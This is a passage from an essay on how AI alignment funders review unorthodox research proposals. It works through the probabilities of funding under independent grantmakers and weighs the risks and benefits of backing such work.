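Reviewers may also rely more on what they can judge. Franzoni and Veugelers report that reviewers give a proposal's approach and methods about twice as much weight as its potential impact. If alignment reviewers do the same, an ambitious agenda with an undeveloped method will score badly even with reviewers who accept its premises.

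Alignment is a small field in which reviewers often know the applicants, so a good reputation probably protects novel work at least as well as it seems to at the European Research Council. An unorthodox proposal may face a large penalty if it comes from an unknown researcher but none if it comes from a famous one. This prediction is about 75% likely. A funder could test it by hiding applicants' names from a random half of its reviewers. If the gap between unknown and well-known researchers' unorthodox proposals stayed the same when names were hidden, the prediction would fail. The test would be less sensitive if reviewers recognized some applicants from their ideas.

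### When individual grantmakers help

In the earlier example, proposal B, which had divided its reviewers, needed approval from only one of three grantmakers. Its chance of funding was 0.784 if the three judged independently, but 0.4 if they always agreed.

Real grantmakers are somewhere in between. Let *s* be the share of proposals on which all three think alike because they share a doctrine or trust the same advisers. Suppose they judge the rest independently. B's chance is then

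$$P = 0.4s + 0.784(1-s).$$

If the three grantmakers think alike half the time, the chance that at least one funds the proposal is 0.59. If they think alike nine times out of ten, the chance falls to 0.44, so the second and third grantmakers add almost nothing to it.

A very unpopular agenda needs many more independent grantmakers. If only one grantmaker in 20 would support it, it has a 14% chance of finding a supporter among three independent grantmakers and a 64% chance among 20. The supporter also needs a budget large enough to matter.

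Independence among grantmakers is hard to achieve in a field where people train and work together. According to MATS, one of Coefficient Giving's program officers came from Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, and now mentors trainees on the funder's team. Hiring from within the field is a sensible way to find skilled staff, but colleagues with the same training are likely to overlook the same things. Adding one grantmaker from another field or with different views about AI would probably help unorthodox work more than adding several from the same circle.

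Grantmakers must also be willing to use their discretion. ARPA-E encouraged risk, and its directors often overruled reviewers. NSF staff, by contrast, left most of their exploratory budget unspent. An alignment grantmaker who expects criticism for a strange grant may also be more cautious than a panel. The Long-Term Future Fund's outgoing lead had no panel to persuade but still avoided grants that might embarrass the fund's host.

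Individual grantmakers with separate budgets, different views and real freedom would probably (about 70%) fund more unorthodox alignment work than a panel that averages scores, given the same applications. The estimate would be higher without slight evidence against it from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, where agent foundations projects received a larger share of their money from the averaged valuations than other projects did. There is little reason to expect grantmakers who share a network and a doctrine to fund more unorthodox work than a panel would.

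A funder could test both claims by asking each grantmaker to choose projects privately before the group meets, then comparing those choices with a ranking by average score. The case for individual discretion would be much weaker if a varied group's private choices were no more unorthodox than the ranking. Shared doctrine would matter less than assumed here if like-minded grantmakers chose many more unorthodox projects individually than by averaging their scores.

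### Reasons not to favor unorthodox work

Most unorthodox proposals may deserve rejection. Franzoni and Veugelers note that many novel or risky proposals have no real potential for a breakthrough, and consider it an open question whether a more welcoming review process would fund more of those that do.

Adding independent grantmakers makes this problem worse. Suppose there are ten bad unorthodox proposals for every good one, and each grantmaker approves the good one with probability 0.4 and each bad one with probability 0.1. One grantmaker funds 0.4 good projects and one bad project on average, so 29% of the grants are good. Three independent grantmakers together fund an average of 0.78 good projects and 2.7 bad ones, so the share of good grants falls to 22%.

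Some projects could also do harm beyond wasting the grant. A new design for safer AI might mainly help make AI more powerful, and nobody can take it back after publication. A developer might trust an unsound method and release a dangerous system. Because of the unilateralist's curse, a funder should want broad agreement before paying for such projects, though most purely mathematical work would not need that agreement.

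Funding projects in stages would limit the money lost on mistakes. Franzoni and Veugelers think this suits projects that can start small and be tested quickly, which is unusual in the natural sciences because much of the work needs expensive equipment. Much alignment theory needs only salaries, so a small first grant is practical. But it is hard to agree on a milestone when supporters and doubters disagree about what would count as progress.

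The best argument for accepting a high failure rate is that mainstream approaches might all fail for the same reason. Suppose they share an assumption that has a 30% chance of being wrong, and an unorthodox agenda would have a 5% chance of success in that case. Funding it adds 0.3 × 0.05, or 1.5 percentage points, to the overall chance of solving the problem. The same money would do more for mainstream research only if it raised the chance of success by more than about 2 points in the 70% of cases where the assumption holds. A gain that large is more plausible when mainstream work is short of money. The argument also fails if the unorthodox agenda depends on the same assumption, or if its chance of success is nearer 0.1% than 5%.

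Even if a funder is right to support more of this work, there is about an 85% chance that most of the additional grants will produce nothing that researchers outside the agenda use within five years. If more than half produced something useful to outsiders, funders would have been much too strict.
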